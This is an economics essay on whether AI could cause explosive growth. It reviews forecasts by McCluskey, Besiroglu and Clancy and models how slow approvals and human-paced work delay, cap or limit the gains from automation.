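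Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, makes the boldest forecast, expecting growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fast case. The difference comes almost entirely from when he expects capable robots. McCluskey thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around 2030, but he reads the slow case as assuming this won't happen until the 2040s or later. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

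He expects weak links to remain after 2030 but thinks most of them won't involve human labour. Energy, for example, could become the main limit. His conclusion that σ will then stop mattering seems too strong, because σ measures how far any slow input, whether nurses or electricity, holds back the rest. The slow input could grow faster, however, because robots could build power stations much faster than a population can add nurses.

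McCluskey's argument also depends on trends in software tasks carrying over to physical work, and the length of tasks that AI can complete is a poor guide to the speed of work that involves other people. Energy is partly an institutional limit too, because power plants need land, permits and grid connections. People may still have to approve new plants even if building them no longer requires human labour.

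### Besiroglu and Clancy on explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch, and the economist Matt Clancy debated whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. They defined this as growth of at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, assuming AI could do the vast majority of human work.

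Besiroglu's case starts from the theory that growth comes from people's ideas. Twice as many people with twice as much equipment produce more than twice as much, because they also find more ideas that everyone can use. Human population can grow by only a few percent a year, which limits this growth. If AI can replace workers, investment can increase the number of AI workers much faster. Electricity and computers did not have this effect because neither was a close substitute for a person.

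He does not think a few tasks that only people can do would prevent an explosion. Even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks, he argues, automating the rest could raise output by a factor of ten or a hundred. A simplified version of the weak-link model supports the lower end of that range. In this version, people do every task at first, then machines become infinitely productive at three quarters of them and all the workers move to the rest. Output rises about sevenfold if σ is 0.3 and sixteenfold if it is 0.5. A sixteenfold rise over 15 years would mean growth of 20% a year, which meets the definition of an explosion, even though growth would then slow sharply. Over 60 years, the same rise would mean less than 5% a year.

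The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its eventual extent. Besiroglu expects most of it to happen within a few decades, because computing power for AI has grown so quickly. He also thinks difficult bottlenecks would delay explosive growth but not prevent it. Once machines took over the last tasks, all the capacity those tasks had held back would come into use at once.

Clancy replies that people have automated work for more than a century without growth speeding up. In his simple example, machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, which lets people concentrate on the rest, but discoveries also become 1% harder, so growth stays the same. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI. Each would be manageable alone, and their effects would vary by industry. Many of his examples involve permission, such as environmental assessments for buildings, clinical trials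 for drugs, clearance for autonomous aircraft, and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers.

Besiroglu answers that such large potential gains would give people powerful reasons to remove or bypass these rules. Regulators did move much faster during the pandemic, when delay was obviously harmful, but Texas stopped approving data centres' grid connections while companies were eager to spend billions there. Besiroglu also raises the possibility, which he calls very unfortunate, that the owners of AI could weaken democratic control and shape the rules themselves. Growth would then speed up because other people had lost their say in those rules.

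In a longer review the same year, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but concluded that nobody should be highly confident of it.

### Growing without the slow institutions

An economy can grow quickly while some institutions stay slow if it can avoid relying on them. It could do this through new firms, permissive countries or largely automated supply chains, but each route would still require some permissions.

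| Route | What it could avoid | Permission it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | Internal sign-offs and old working habits | Professional licences, building permits, grid connections and approval of regulated products |
| Permissive countries | Slow permits and trials at home | Access to foreign chips, materials and customers, and approval wherever they sell regulated products |
| Largely automated supply chains | Most hiring and much bargaining between firms | Land, mining and emissions permits, and a government that protects the owner's property |

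New firms can take business from slow companies, but they still need approval from slow regulators. A start-up that wants to build houses or sell medicines must deal with the same councils and agencies as established firms, often with less experience.

If one country is permissive, slow institutions elsewhere could delay fast world growth without preventing it. Suppose a country produces 1% of the world's output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. At first, world growth rises only from 3% to about 3.3%. After 20 years, the country produces about half the world's output and world growth is more than 16%.

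A country could grow from 1% to half of world output only if it could keep growing without the rest of the world. Besiroglu points to the double-digit growth of China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore as evidence that very fast growth is possible. But those economies were catching up with existing technology, and they exported much of what they made. A country that reached half of world output would soon run out of foreign customers, so its own people or companies would have to buy most of what it made. If it also needed a foreign component that it couldn't replace, its growth would eventually fall towards the growth rate of that component's supply.

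Permissive places can also become more restrictive, as Texas did when it paused grid connections for data centres. Rapid growth puts more pressure on land, water and power, which gives neighbours more reasons to object.

Automated supply chains would remove most of the labour from production. McCluskey thinks any human tasks that resist automation won't be ones needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire", but Musk's company SpaceX needed a state permit for its data-centre project in Texas, and robots could not have issued that permit. Such permissions may still be few compared with the output they allow, especially if one company owns the mines, factories and power plants and builds on remote land.

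An automated supply chain built to avoid slow institutions could grow quickly without the whole economy growing quickly. If robots made ten times as many machines, but people mostly wanted better care, housing near their jobs and more years of healthy life, the machines would become cheap and make up a smaller share of total spending. To keep overall growth high, the automated sector would have to provide those things too, and several of them involve the slow institutions.

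### A delay, a cap or a lasting limit

A slow human step can delay growth, cap the total gain from AI or limit the growth rate, and these effects change a forecast in very different ways.

Suppose approval delays every new technology by four years, but any number of technologies can wait at the same time. The economy then follows the path it would have followed anyway, four years later. If output would otherwise double every five years, it is 43% lower at any given moment than it would be without the delay, but it grows just as fast.

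Waiting for approval limits the growth rate if each technology has to build on the last. Suppose each generation raises output by 20% and takes six months to develop. Without approvals, output grows by 44% a year. If work on the next generation can start only after a four-year approval, output grows by about 4% a year.

An economy like the one with goods and care illustrates the difference between a cap and a limit on the growth rate. A share of today's work runs at a fixed human pace, and machines do the rest. Amdahl's law gives the rise in income when the rise in machine productivity is used as the speed-up of the machines' share.

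Suppose machine productivity doubles every five years, so it reaches 64 times today's level after 30 years. The table shows income after 30 years as a multiple of today's, with growth in the thirtieth year in brackets. The columns differ in how fast the human-paced share shrinks.

| Human-paced share today | Never shrinks | Shrinks 2% a year | Shrinks 4% a year | Shrinks 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
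| 10% | 8.8 (1.8%) | 14 (4.7%) | 22 (7.8%) | 51 (14%) |
| 30% | 3.2 (0.5%) | 5.7 (3.0%) | 9.8 (5.6%) | 36 (13%) |
| 50% | 2.0 (0.2%) | 3.5 (2.5%) | 6.2 (5.0%) | 27 (13%) |

If the human-paced share never shrinks, income cannot exceed a fixed cap, and growth fades as income nears it. With a share of 10%, the cap is 10 times today's income. If the share keeps shrinking, income has no cap, but growth eventually settles near the rate at which the share shrinks or the rate at which machines improve, whichever is slower. If the share shrinks by 2% a year, long-run growth is about 2%, however good the machines become.

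Two forecasters who agree on today's human-paced share can therefore make very different forecasts if they expect it to shrink at different rates. With a share of 30% today, income after 30 years is 5.7 times today's level if the share shrinks by 2% a year and 36 times if it shrinks by 10% a year. The starting share matters less when it shrinks quickly. McCluskey's forecast of 30% growth is outside the table's range because the table assumes that machines double their productivity every five years, which is an improvement of only 15% a year. To reach 30% growth, machine productivity would have to rise much faster and the human-paced share would have to shrink much faster.

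The 2% and 4% columns are close to Jones and Tonetti's estimates of how fast machines have taken over human tasks, which are 1.7% a year for American business and 4.2% for the computer industry. But those estimates cover all kinds of labour. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for work that has to wait for permission, and the share of such work can also grow, as the lengthening waits for American grid connections suggest.
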